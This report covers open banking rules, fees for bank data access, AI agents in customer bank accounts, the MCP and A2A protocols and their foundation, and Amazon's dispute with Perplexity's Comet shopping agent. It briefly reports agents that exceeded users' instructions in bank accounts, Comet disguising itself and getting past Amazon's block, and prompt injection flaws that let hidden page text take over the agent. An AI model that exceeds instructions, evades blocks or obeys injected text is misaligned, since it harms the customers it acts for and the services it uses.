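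Several standards resulted. The Berlin Group, an association of banks and payment companies, wrote one that banks in many countries adopted. French banks mostly used one from STET, a payments company that the large French banks own, and Poland had its own. Two banks that followed the same standard could still differ in the fields they filled in and the steps they required of customers. In June 2020 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates national supervisors, had to list practices that counted as illegal obstacles, such as making customers confirm to the bank a consent they had already given the app.

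A new firm with a licence valid in every EU country therefore still could not reach every bank with one piece of software. Aggregators translated between the banks' interfaces, as they had between web pages, and Visa bought one of the largest, the Swedish company Tink, for €1.8 billion in 2022. The directive had opened the banks, but without a common standard it also created a business for aggregators, whose customers paid them to connect to the different interfaces.

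In June 2023 the European Commission proposed a Payment Services Regulation and a third directive to replace these rules. It chose not to impose a single API, partly because banks had already spent heavily on their existing APIs. The Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The new law will make a dedicated interface the normal route, drop the general duty to keep a fallback, prohibit a longer list of obstacles, and give customers a dashboard where they can see and withdraw permissions. The 2018 rules still govern access in late 2026 because the transition is long. On the same day in June 2023, the Commission also proposed a separate regulation to extend data sharing to loans, investments and insurance. This regulation would let the company that holds the data charge for access. Negotiators had not agreed on it by the end of 2025.

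### Effects on entry and lending

*Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj, Buchak and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It found that 49 countries had adopted open banking policies, and that the number of venture capital deals in fintech firms rose by about half after a country adopted one. Part of the rise might have come anyway, because governments don't adopt these policies at random, and fintech firms may lobby more successfully in countries where their industry is about to grow. British data on individual customers and firms give the result some support. Consumers who shared data gained access to financial advice and credit, and small businesses formed new borrowing relationships with fintech lenders.

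In *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing*, Rachel Nam studied loan applications to a large German fintech lender. Applicants who shared their account data were more likely to get a loan and paid lower interest. Riskier applicants were more willing to share, presumably because their poor credit scores left them with less to lose.

In *Open Banking*, He, Huang and Zhou (2023) showed in theory how the gain could reverse. When many applicants share their data, lenders draw conclusions about those who don't, so refusing hurts even someone who only wants privacy. And if fintech lenders were already good at judging borrowers, getting the bank's data can give them such an advantage that the bank competes less hard. Under some conditions every borrower ends up worse off, including those who chose to share. The model of Babina and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. Customers who are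 expensive to serve or who value privacy pay higher prices, while data used only for advice benefits everyone. None of these results measures whether people moved to better bank accounts, the CMA's original aim.

### The American rule and the price of data

In the United States, Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires financial institutions to give consumers their account data on request. It leaves the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which finished its rule in October 2024. By then, at least 100 million consumers had authorised outside firms to access their data through scraping or private API agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service.

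The rule covered certain non-bank firms and deposit-taking institutions with at least $850 million in assets. They would have to provide 24 months of transactions, account terms and personal account information in electronic form, without charging the consumer or the outside firm receiving the data. The outside firm could collect only what it reasonably needed for the service the customer had asked for, and would have to ask for the customer's permission again after a year. The largest institutions had until April 2026 to comply and the smallest until 2030. Britain had ordered its banks to produce one technical standard, but the CFPB relied on industry bodies and recognised the Financial Data Exchange, whose members include both banks and fintech firms.

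The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, sued the CFPB on the day it issued the rule, together with the Kentucky Bankers Association and Forcht Bank, a community bank in Kentucky. They argued that Congress had given the data right to consumers, and that the CFPB had no authority to extend it to commercial middlemen or to stop banks from recovering their costs. After the change of administration, the CFPB asked the court in May 2025 to strike the rule down. The court allowed the Financial Technology Association, a trade group whose members include Plaid, to defend the rule in the CFPB's place.

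In July 2025 JPMorgan disrupted the plan to drop the rule by telling aggregators that it would start charging them. Crypto firms, whose customers need bank connections to move money in and out, complained to the White House, according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*. On 29 July the CFPB asked the court to pause the case, citing "recent events in the marketplace", and said it would rewrite the rule.

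In September JPMorgan and Plaid announced that Plaid had agreed to pay fees. *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* (2025), from Bloomberg Government, described how quickly the fintech side's position weakened. Aggregators had been united in refusing to negotiate, and a trade group that included Plaid was about to sue over the fees. Dan Quan, a former CFPB official, told the outlet, "The biggest player has already caved." Justin Schardin, an analyst, expected the CFPB to find it hard to ban fees again once banks were collecting them. By April 2026 JPMorgan had agreements covering all the aggregator traffic on its APIs.

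Two figures appear in almost every account of this dispute. The first, 1.89 billion requests a month, comes from an internal JPMorgan memo that CNBC reported in August 2025. It is the bank's own count of aggregators' requests in June 2025, and by the same count customers initiated only 13 per cent of them. The second, $300 million a year, is what JPMorgan's proposed prices would have cost Plaid alone, according to a Forbes report in July 2025. That was more than three quarters of Plaid's revenue for the previous year, but it was an opening demand, and the companies have not disclosed what Plaid agreed to pay. At June's rate, $300 million a year would come to 1.3 cents a request even if Plaid had made all of them.

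### The argument over fees

A secure interface costs money to build, and a bank's customers can be harmed if other companies use it carelessly. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, called free access "government-mandated subsidization of other companies' business models". Banks also say that companies in other industries charge for their APIs. JPMorgan's count of requests gives the banks' case some support, because an aggregator that pays nothing per request has no reason to refresh an account once a day instead of ten times. Plaid replied that its customers had authorised the background requests when they connected their accounts. These requests also let a budgeting app warn customers about an overdraft when the app is not open.

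The fintech firms' larger claim is that fees protect the banks from competition. In a letter to the CFPB, the trade groups accused the largest banks of wanting to weaken data sharing to keep their market position. JPMorgan's price list gives this claim some support, because payment companies reportedly faced the highest fees, according to the Congressional Research Service. An app that pays a shop straight from a checking account takes a sale away from the credit and debit cards that earn banks fees. A fee meant to recover the cost of answering a data request would not depend much on how the recipient uses the data. Payment apps might expose a bank to more fraud, which would justify some difference, but JPMorgan has not published figures showing how much.

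The fee also affects which aggregators can enter the market. JPMorgan has obtained the payment *P* that, under the condition in the first section, makes connection worthwhile for it. Plaid can afford to pay because it spreads the cost over thousands of apps, but a new aggregator would have to find the same money before it had any customers. Laura Huntley, a consultant, made this point to Bloomberg Government about small fintech firms generally. The dispute over access fees for AI assistants on WhatsApp, covered in a later section, also raises the question of who can afford to enter.

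Community banks want the right to charge "reasonable fees", but they also want to keep the 2024 rule's exemption, which spares the smallest of them from building an interface. For a bank with a few thousand customers, the interface is the main cost, regardless of what the bank can charge per request.

The federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the 2024 rule in October 2025. It held that the banks were likely to show that the agency had exceeded its authority and acted arbitrarily, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*. An appeal is on hold while the CFPB rewrites the rule. By the time of the ruling, the agency had received 13,979 public comments on what the new rule should say. In December, it was reportedly running out of funding and might have issued a replacement without asking for further comment. It then obtained more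 money, and Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite* described a return to the ordinary notice-and-comment process.

The CFPB sent a proposed rule to the White House for review in August 2026, the last step before publication for comment, but did not make the text public. In June, the law firm Ballard Spahr had reported that the agency was considering a compromise in which banks must answer a certain number of requests free and can charge for any more. Depending on the threshold, that could address the complaint about constant refreshing and keep access free for light users. The official notice of the review mentioned only a plan to reconsider the 2024 rule, although the headline of PYMNTS's *CFPB Says Data Aggregators Should Pay Fees* suggested that the agency had made a decision. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal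 battle* (Berry, 2026) reported that experts expected a lawsuit whatever the agency chose, from either the banks or the fintech firms depending on the fee terms.

Private agreements have continued to replace passwords. Truist, a large regional bank, agreed in March 2026 to move its customers' Plaid connections to an API. But scraping has not ended. In October 2025, Wells Fargo sent the aggregator Trustly two letters demanding that it stop scraping and connect through Akoya, a data network partly owned by a group of large banks, including Wells Fargo. Trustly removed the bank's logos from its product but was still scraping the following April, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026). Akoya has asked the CFPB to ban scraping and to let banks charge for APIs. If the agency did both, an aggregator that thought the price too high would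 have no other way to get the data, and would lose the bargaining power the industry started with.

### Licences and wrong payments

In Britain and the EU a public authority, rather than the bank, decides which firms can connect to bank accounts. A firm that only reads account data must register with its national regulator, which in Britain is the FCA, and carry insurance against damage it might cause. A firm that starts payments needs a fuller authorisation and, under the EU rules, at least €50,000 of capital. Regulators publish registers of approved firms, and banks check firms' certificates against them. A bank can turn away a listed firm only for specific reasons, such as evidence of fraud, and has to report the refusal. Proposals for certifying AI assistants on Android phones, covered in a later section, also rely on approval by someone other than the company that controls access.

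The American rule of 2024 had no licence and no register of this kind. An outside firm would have qualified by telling the customer what it wanted, obtaining her consent and certifying that it would follow the rule's limits, including federal data-security standards. A bank could have refused access because of a security risk, so in practice each bank would have judged the firms that applied. With the rule blocked, banks and aggregators negotiate liability, security, audits and fees in separate contracts.

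The difference matters most when money goes missing. In Britain, if £900 leaves a customer's account through a payment app and she says she never approved it, her bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, even though the app started the payment. The app's operator must then repay the bank unless it can show that she approved the payment and that nothing went wrong on its side. Its insurance exists partly to cover such repayments. The customer deals only with her bank, and the law already settles how the two companies divide the loss.

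The approval step prevents many such disputes. An AI agent could fill in an ordinary open banking payment, but the customer would still have to confirm the amount and the recipient in her own bank's app. If she approved a payment to the wrong person, the law would generally treat it as authorised. But in Britain, since October 2024, the sending and receiving payment companies have had to reimburse most victims who approve a payment to a fraudster, up to £85,000, and share the cost equally. Neither rule helps a traveller whose agent pays the hotel she chose for the wrong week.

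The CFPB's 2024 rule did not change how liability is divided, so two older regulations apply, Regulation E for electronic transfers and Regulation Z for credit cards. Regulation E limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days, and usually to $500 if she reports it later. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave her means of access to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. A customer who hands over her password may therefore lose the protection. The CFPB has said that a password obtained by fraud does not count as handed over. It is much less clear whether that exception covers software that a customer willingly gave her password and that then did something she had not asked for.

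### AI agents in bank accounts

AI agents have brought back the password problem. A customer can give an agent her bank login and ask it to pay bills, and the bank again sees a correct password. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, cited unnamed people who said large American banks had found such agents in customers' accounts. Some agents appeared to exceed their users' instructions, and some had phoned call centres. The banks often could not tell whether a customer had directed an action. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks the report named, said it had not seen rogue agents on its systems, and Reuters could not immediately confirm the report.

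JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America have publicly described how they restrict AI agents. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon told investors on 13 October 2026, "You don't want rogue agents," and the bank's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said it blocks some services that use customers' passwords to let agents move money. Both executives warned that customers might be liable for what an agent did with their login, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can still give approved data services read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents until it has settled who is liable for the payments they make, and wants a person to approve any transfer out of an account.

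An agent that can make payments can do much more harm than a budgeting app, so the banks' caution is reasonable, and a bank concerned about security would be expected to offer read-only access as a safer substitute. But the banks also have a commercial reason. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that they have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into accounts that pay more. Someone who keeps $10,000 in an account that pays no interest gives up $350 a year if she could earn 3.5 per cent elsewhere. Few people move such sums every month, but an agent would do it without being reminded. American banks are worried that agents will make it too easy for customers to find better accounts, a search that Britain's CMA wanted to make easier.

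Under Wells Fargo terms in force since 24 November 2026, the bank can block any outside AI tool it chooses, and requests from such a tool may count as the customer's own. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) also makes customers responsible for what anyone they give access to does through the bank's own AI tools. Federal law forbids customers to waive the protection of Regulation E, so a bank cannot remove it by contract, but the terms can still affect disputes over whether a transfer was unauthorised. In December, California was examining whether banks are unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

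The CFPB's rewrite could change who may request bank data on a customer's behalf. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a "consumer" includes an agent, trustee or representative acting for an individual, and the 2024 rule relied on this to let fintech firms request data. In August 2025 the agency asked the public who should count as a representative, including whether the term should cover only people and companies with a fiduciary duty. This is a legal obligation to put the customer's interests first, which a budgeting app normally doesn't have.

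The notice did not mention AI agents, and the word "agent" in the act has its ordinary legal meaning, a person or company that acts for someone else. Software cannot legally be one, but the company that runs it might qualify, so under the 2024 rule the maker of an assistant could have disclosed its purposes to the customer and requested data like any other fintech firm. If the CFPB adopts the fiduciary reading, an assistant's maker would have to accept that duty or buy access on the banks' terms. Either way, the right would cover only data. The 2024 rule made banks share the account details needed to start a payment, but other rules govern the payment itself, so an American bank could be required to show an agent the balance and still refuse to let it pay a bill.

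## How rival AI companies came to share MCP and A2A

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 for anyone to use for free, and within about a year its main competitors had built it into their own products. Google did much the same with A2A from April 2025. Since August 2026, a single foundation jointly funded by the competitors has hosted both. No regulator ordered the AI companies to adopt a common standard, whereas Britain's competition authority had ordered the country's nine largest banks to do so.

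### An MCP request

Suppose the traveller from the first section asks her assistant for a flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 14 May, and the airline runs an MCP server. The assistant first needs the server's address, which the assistant's maker may have built in or the traveller may have typed. If the request concerns her own bookings, she logs in with the airline and approves the connection, and the airline issues the assistant a token, much as a bank does in open banking.

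The assistant then asks the server what tools it has, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The airline might offer one tool that searches fares, given two cities and a date, and another that holds a seat. A server can also offer documents to read and ready-made prompts.

The assistant's software passes these descriptions to the AI model along with the traveller's question. The model cannot contact the airline itself, so it writes a short piece of structured text naming a tool and its inputs. If the call needs the traveller's approval, the software asks her first. It then sends the text to the server as a "tool call". The server runs the airline's ordinary fare search and returns the results, which the software adds to the conversation. The model then answers or calls another tool.

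In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), a call contains only a tool's name ("search"), an input (the word "otters"), the protocol version and the application's name. Willison (2026) explained in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* that until July 2026 a call took two requests. The application first opened a session and received a session number, then sent the call with the number attached. Large services spread their traffic over many machines, so whichever machine received the call had to know about the session.

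The Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026 removed sessions, so any of a server's machines can now answer any call. If a server has to remember something, such as a seat on hold, it gives the assistant a reference to send back with the next call, according to the protocol's changelog. The list of tools no longer varies between connections, so an application can keep a copy instead of requesting it each time. These changes save money for the companies that own the tools, because they pay to run the servers.

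### A task under A2A

The hotel chain in the same example has its own agent and publishes an "agent card", a file that lists what the agent can do and how to reach it. The traveller's assistant reads the card and asks for a double room for two nights at up to €150 a night. The hotel's agent opens a task with its own number and a status. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists four of the statuses: submitted, working, completed and failed. Another is for a task that is waiting for more information. If the hotel has only a smaller room at that price, its agent can set the task to waiting and ask whether the traveller would take it. The assistant answers under the same number, perhaps hours later, and the task ends with a confirmation.

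An assistant keeps control of the plan when it calls an MCP tool, but an agent it contacts through A2A makes its own plan. One booking can involve both protocols, since the hotel's agent would deal with the assistant through A2A and probably use MCP to look up free rooms in the chain's reservation system. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) therefore describes the protocols as complementary, each defining a different boundary within the same system. The traveller's limit of €150 reaches the hotel's agent in an A2A message, but neither protocol makes that agent respect the limit when it calls the reservation system. A later section covers what the protocols record about who authorised what.

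The division between tools and agents is not strict. The hotel could present its booking agent as an MCP tool, and MCP now has its own tasks for calls that take a long time. A developer who already runs MCP servers may see no need for A2A. But companies can support both, as Google, Microsoft and Amazon do.

### From two protocols to one foundation

OpenAI's decision to adopt MCP mattered most for the standard, because ChatGPT had far more users than Anthropic's assistant, Claude. OpenAI had already tried its own connection system, ChatGPT plugins, which it launched in March 2023 and closed in April 2024. In March 2025 it added MCP to its kit for building agents and promised support in ChatGPT. Google and Microsoft announced support that spring. By December 2025 developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, according to Linux Foundation figures in The Decoder's *Big AI's biggest names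 rally around the Agentic AI Foundation*.

Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, in June. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Cisco, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined Google as founding organisations. IBM had published its own Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (May 2025) placed the two protocols in different tiers, along with MCP and a fourth protocol for agents that find each other without a central intermediary. But IBM's protocol and A2A both carried messages between agents, and in August 2025 IBM merged its protocol into A2A and joined A2A's steering committee.

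IBM gave up its own standard for a common one, a choice that leaves a firm better off in Simcoe and Watson's game. IBM sells software and consulting to companies that use agents from many suppliers, so it probably had more to gain from a common standard than from owning a small one.

The Agentic AI Foundation began with Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App. Block asked the Linux Foundation about a neutral home for goose, an open-source agent it had released in January 2025. Anthropic also wanted a neutral home for MCP. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that the two companies felt stronger with one foundation than with two, and that OpenAI quickly joined them. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for a software project's instructions to coding agents. The foundation opened on 9 December 2025, and Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists eight top-tier "Platinum" members: AWS,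 Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

A2A reached version 1.0, its first stable specification, in March 2026. Its additions included signed agent cards, which let an assistant check that a card comes from the hotel it names. In August A2A moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio to the Agentic AI Foundation. By then the Agentic AI Foundation had more than 250 members, up from fewer than 40 at its launch, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*.

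Usage is harder to measure than membership. Soria Parra and Delimarsky's *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (2026) reports that MCP's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month in July 2026. Automated systems make many of these downloads, often repeating them whenever a programmer changes the code, so the figure shows that MCP is common in software development but not how many people use it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, though some may support it in name only. It also gives examples of actual use, such as Huawei making A2A the standard link between the assistant on its phones and the agents inside apps.

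### Why the companies agreed

The first section described how a large platform can give up its lead over smaller rivals by connecting to them. AI companies had little such lead to lose, because most of what their assistants needed to reach belonged to others. An airline, for example, owns its fares, and it can make the same fare search work with both Claude and ChatGPT, as it usually wants to. AOL had more to lose because its members' buddy lists existed only on its own servers. Google and Microsoft do own services that agents need to reach, such as email and documents, but they could adopt MCP and still decide which agents to admit.

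Every AI company also had to pay for connectors, but that cost only partly explains why rivals came to share MCP. If a company supported 1,000 popular services and each connector cost $10,000 a year, it would spend $10 million a year, which OpenAI could easily pay and a new company could not. On cost alone, OpenAI had a reason to keep its own system and leave smaller rivals with the expense. But no AI company could write connectors to its business customers' private databases and internal software, because outsiders cannot get into them. MCP left that work to the owner of each system, who is more willing to do it when the connector works with every assistant.

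The AI companies earned their money from models, mainly through subscriptions and charges for the amount of text a model processes. Tool descriptions, requests and results all count as text, so a model connected to more tools does more billable work. This is *C* in the condition, the additional profit on other products, and several founders of the foundation also stood to gain it. AWS, Google and Microsoft rent out the computers that agents run on, Cloudflare hosts MCP servers, and Bloomberg sells data regardless of which assistant requests it. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that the companies "want to make a market here". This incentive could weaken for OpenAI, which began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, because a company that funds its assistant with advertising has more to lose when a user's request passes through another company's agent.

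These reasons fit OpenAI less well than Anthropic. A shared standard helps the smaller assistant more, so Katz and Shapiro would have expected the company with the most users to resist. The failure of plugins probably lowered OpenAI's estimate of the value of an exclusive system. Plugins had not become valuable enough for OpenAI to keep, even with ChatGPT's large audience, so it gave up little by adopting a competitor's protocol.

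Anthropic's head start may also explain why OpenAI chose MCP in particular. When OpenAI adopted it, developers had been writing MCP servers for four months, and OpenAI would have had to persuade them to redo that work for a standard of its own. Anthropic had in effect made the public commitment that settles Simcoe and Watson's game. But IBM gained nothing from its head start over Google, perhaps because Google had signed up far more partners, and a head start cannot explain why OpenAI wanted a common standard at all.

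Fear of depending on a rival explains the foundation better than it explains the adoption of MCP. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted MCP while Anthropic still controlled it. They ran little risk, because if Anthropic had used MCP against them, they could have copied and changed the protocol under its licence or done without it. Willison recalls that interest in MCP faded somewhat late in 2025, when developers noticed that an agent with command-line access could do most of the same things more flexibly. He returned to MCP in July 2026, partly because tools are easier to audit than an agent with free use of a computer.

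The competitors could not copy the name or the right to decide what went into the next official version. The foundation's chief technology officer, Manik Surtani, was referring to that right when he told a conference in October 2026, "A protocol owned by one vendor is private property" (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*). Google gave up control of A2A after two months, while Anthropic took a year to give up control of MCP. Google's A2A partners included AWS and Microsoft, which compete with it for the same cloud customers and so had more reason to want Google's control removed before they built on the protocol.

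*AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (2025) warned that dominant companies might push their own protocols, which would slow the spread of open standards. But MCP spread quickly, and the largest AI company adopted it within months. The warning is more relevant to companies that control what agents need to reach, such as the shops, phones and messaging apps in the next four sections. Neither Apple nor Meta took a Platinum seat, and the companies that did join the foundation did not promise to let agents in. JPMorgan became a member in February 2026 and was still blocking some agent services in October. Amazon holds a Platinum seat through AWS, while its retail business is in court against a shopping agent.

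### Who runs the foundation

Companies pay for a say in how the foundation is run. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*, a Platinum member pays $350,000 for a guaranteed seat on the governing board, full voting rights, and influence over the budget and the approval of new projects. There are eight Platinum seats, and none is available. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect someone to a shared seat. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on how many people they employ. Companies that don't already belong to the Linux Foundation pay more than these prices. Non-profits, universities and government agencies can join for free but have no vote.

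These terms favour the founders. The foundation had 18 Gold members at its launch, and Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced another 18 in February. At listed prices, those 36 companies pay $7.2 million a year in total, while the eight Platinum members pay $2.8 million and hold eight board seats. Zhong Wu, an engineering executive at Shopify, joined the board in January to represent the Gold members. David Nalley of AWS chairs the board.

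The board, which does not write the protocols, appointed a technical committee with one person from each Platinum member. The committee decides what a new project must do to join and reviews each proposal. It records its meetings, and anyone can watch. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026) also describes seven working groups on subjects such as identity, security and agentic commerce. Companies at every membership level can take part in them, but only Platinum and Gold members supply the chairs.

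Each project's maintainers decide on changes to its text. MCP has a group of core maintainers with two lead maintainers, Den Delimarsky and David Soria Parra, and anyone can send them a written proposal. In November 2026 they moved to two releases a year and added a release manager. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) acknowledged in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* that contributors previously had to piece together the timetable from meeting notes and online discussions. A published timetable helps outsiders more than maintainers, who attend the meetings anyway.

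On the Agentic AI Foundation's second day, Melvin Carvalho criticised its membership fees on a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list, calling them "a pay for access model" and wondering whether there was room for a royalty-free effort alongside the foundation. Cornejo (2025) replied that the W3C and the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software, also charge fees, mostly to pay their staff. Cornejo is right about the fees but does not address the influence they can buy. Each W3C member organisation has one vote whatever it pays, whereas Eclipse and the Agentic AI Foundation give their highest-paying members seats on the board.

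The Linux Foundation answers such criticism by saying that "no single member can steer things unilaterally", since maintainers make the technical decisions and the foundation holds the trademarks. This prevents control by one company, but the eight companies could still exercise control together. If a newcomer asked the foundation to host a protocol that competed with MCP, people from the eight companies, including the two that started MCP and A2A, would review the application. The newcomer could still publish its protocol elsewhere, and could use MCP or propose changes to it without joining anything.

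Influence over the wording of MCP depends more on staff than on fees. Soria Parra, who created the protocol with a colleague, works for Anthropic. He is a lead maintainer of Agent Skills, a format that Anthropic gave to the foundation in October 2026. Its maintainers include engineers from Google and OpenAI, and all of them serve as individuals. But their employers pay their salaries, and a small company can rarely spare an engineer for months of specification work. In *A Stronger Voice*, which the foundation published, Pineda (2026) conceded that the route for members who wanted to contribute had been "foggy".

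OpenAI and Anthropic were cooperating before the foundation opened. Nalley credits the foundation's neutral structure for MCP Apps, an extension from January 2026 that lets a tool show a form or chart inside the conversation. The two companies developed it together, and the same interface now works in both ChatGPT and Claude. But people from both companies had published a joint proposal for it in November 2025, several weeks before the foundation opened. Neutral ownership may still have made the companies more willing to finish the work.

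Unlike the authorities behind open banking, the foundation does not license anyone. MCP links applications and servers that may have no prior relationship, and Nalley writes that criminals can exploit this by tricking users into granting access. One of the maintainers' remedies is for each application to publish a document about itself that servers can check. These measures do not determine who pays for a wrong booking, which depends on ordinary law and any contracts between the airline, the assistant's maker and the traveller.

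### The Interoperable Context letter

In December 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, published an open letter about what agents learn from their users. Interoperable Context (2026) commits the four companies to supporting standards that let customers carry "context" from one agent to another. They promise to adopt and extend existing standards and to develop new ones together where none exist. Their examples are a knowledge base that several agents share, instructions and skills that work in any agent, and documents that one agent writes and another can use. The letter sets no deadline and includes no test of whether a signatory has met its commitments.

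It also has an exception. The signatories write that users and platforms "may reasonably expect" conversation histories, memories and personalisation to stay private within an agent or the platform that hosts it. Yet their definition of context includes "our habits and preferences" and what a good email looks like, which an assistant mostly learns from conversations and stores as memories. A traveller who moved to a new assistant under these terms could bring her packing list and expense template, but not her dislike of early flights unless she had written it down.

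Privacy is a good reason for some of this, since conversations with an assistant can include medical worries or other people's secrets that nobody would want every connected agent to read. But the letter treats the expectations of users and platforms as the same, even though a user who wants to leave and the company she is leaving want opposite things. Bank transactions are sensitive too, but open banking shares them with the customer's permission, and the signatories could have promised the same for memories.

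According to *英伟达、微软、OpenAI 宣布结盟以推动AI智能体数据互通* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, Notion began the effort and approached Microsoft. Notion's founder, Ivan Zhao, told Bloomberg that in the previous month, agents had produced more of the data in Notion than people had. He said that nobody could yet make skills, memories and plugins properly interoperable. The letter promises progress on skills and plugins but lists memories among the data that can stay private.

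The terms suit Notion. If agents become interchangeable and all work from one knowledge base, the company that stores it becomes harder to replace. Microsoft is in a similar position because its customers keep their documents in its software, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry. Of the four, OpenAI would lose most if users could move their memories, since ChatGPT has stored them for hundreds of millions of people.

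Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta were not among the signatories on 7 December. Anthropic's absence stands out because the letter praises MCP and Agent Skills, both of which Anthropic started. The letter was new and open to further companies, so not having signed does not amount to a refusal. But for a person moving between ChatGPT and Claude or Gemini, only OpenAI had made the letter's promise.

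AI companies only partly follow a pattern of sharing technology that connects agents and keeping technology that makes customers less likely to leave. Memories fit this pattern, and *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) describes similar economics, in which firms restrict interoperability to keep switching costs high. Two of the foundation's newer projects fit less well. Anthropic gave away its skills format, which could have kept customers from leaving because a company that has written hundreds of skills for Claude would find it expensive to rewrite them. OpenAI contributed Open Responses, a common format for requests to AI models, which makes it easier for a developer to replace OpenAI's models with a competitor's.

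Both companies gave away formats that they could hardly have kept to themselves. In October 2025 Anthropic launched its format for skills, which are folders containing a text file of instructions. Within weeks, developers had made the format work in rival coding agents, and a year later more than 70 products supported it, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). Competitors had also been copying OpenAI's request formats for years. Once rivals can copy a format, its owner gains more from leading the shared version than from trying to keep the original exclusive.

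Memories are different because they sit on the company's servers, where competitors can't reach them. Users can get some of them out. ChatGPT lets people download their conversations, and EU data protection law gives people the right to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided. A user can also ask her old assistant to write down what it remembers about her, then paste the answer into the new one. But the new assistant gets only a one-time copy, so if she keeps using both, neither will learn what she later tells the other.

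## Amazon: suing a shopping agent while joining a shopping standard

The AI companies that agreed on MCP and A2A mostly needed access to services they didn't own. Amazon owns one of those services, the world's largest online shop, and it also rents computers to AI companies and builds its own agents. In 2026 it joined the council behind a shared standard for shopping agents while trying to keep other companies' agents out of its shop. Its longest dispute has been with Perplexity, a company known for its AI search engine.

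Perplexity launched its Comet web browser in July 2025, at first for subscribers paying $200 a month, and made it free in October. Comet runs on the user's own computer like any other browser, but has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can operate websites on the user's behalf.

Suppose a customer who has logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy a kettle for under $40. Comet loads a page from Amazon, and the Assistant sends a screenshot of it, with her request, to Perplexity's servers. The AI there works out the next step, such as typing "kettle" into the search box, and sends back an instruction. The Assistant carries it out in the browser, Amazon returns a page of kettles, and the Assistant takes another screenshot. This continues until the Assistant has placed the order. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026),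 from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, stresses that only the browser contacts Amazon. Its requests come from the customer's computer, under her login, while Perplexity receives pictures of whatever is on her screen.

Perplexity had tried a simpler method in November 2024, when its "Buy with Pro" feature ordered goods through a few Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed itself. In the letter *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) wrote that this broke the Prime terms and could have made it hard for customers to return goods. Perplexity agreed to stop using agents in the shop until the two companies had settled on terms. They never did, and nine months later Amazon found Comet there.

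### Disguise, security and advertising

Every browser sends websites a user-agent string, a short line of text that gives its name and version. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, so Amazon could not easily tell the Assistant from a person using Chrome. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves. The law firm Ropes & Gray writes that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. Perplexity presumably declined because it did not want the Assistant blocked.

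Amazon's engineers therefore had to search network traffic and browser data for a pattern unique to Comet. They found one and blocked the Assistant on 19 August 2025. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that got past the block. AOL ended a similar cycle in 1999 by using a flaw in its own program as a check, but Amazon cannot do the same because its customers use browsers that other companies write.

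Amazon also objected that Comet was unsafe. Researchers at the browser company Brave and the security firm LayerX had found several flaws in it between August and October 2025. Some allowed prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page takes control of the agent that reads it. Kaba added that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords, payment details and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them secure. Perplexity replied that it stored login details only on the customer's device (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Both statements can be true, since a company's terms may permit more than its software does. But even if no one learns a customer's password, an agent that a malicious page has taken over can act in her account.

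Amazon also argued in its letter that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, and that it did not offer to add a purchase to a delivery already on its way. These are weak reasons for a ban, because a customer who finds that the Assistant shops badly can stop using it.

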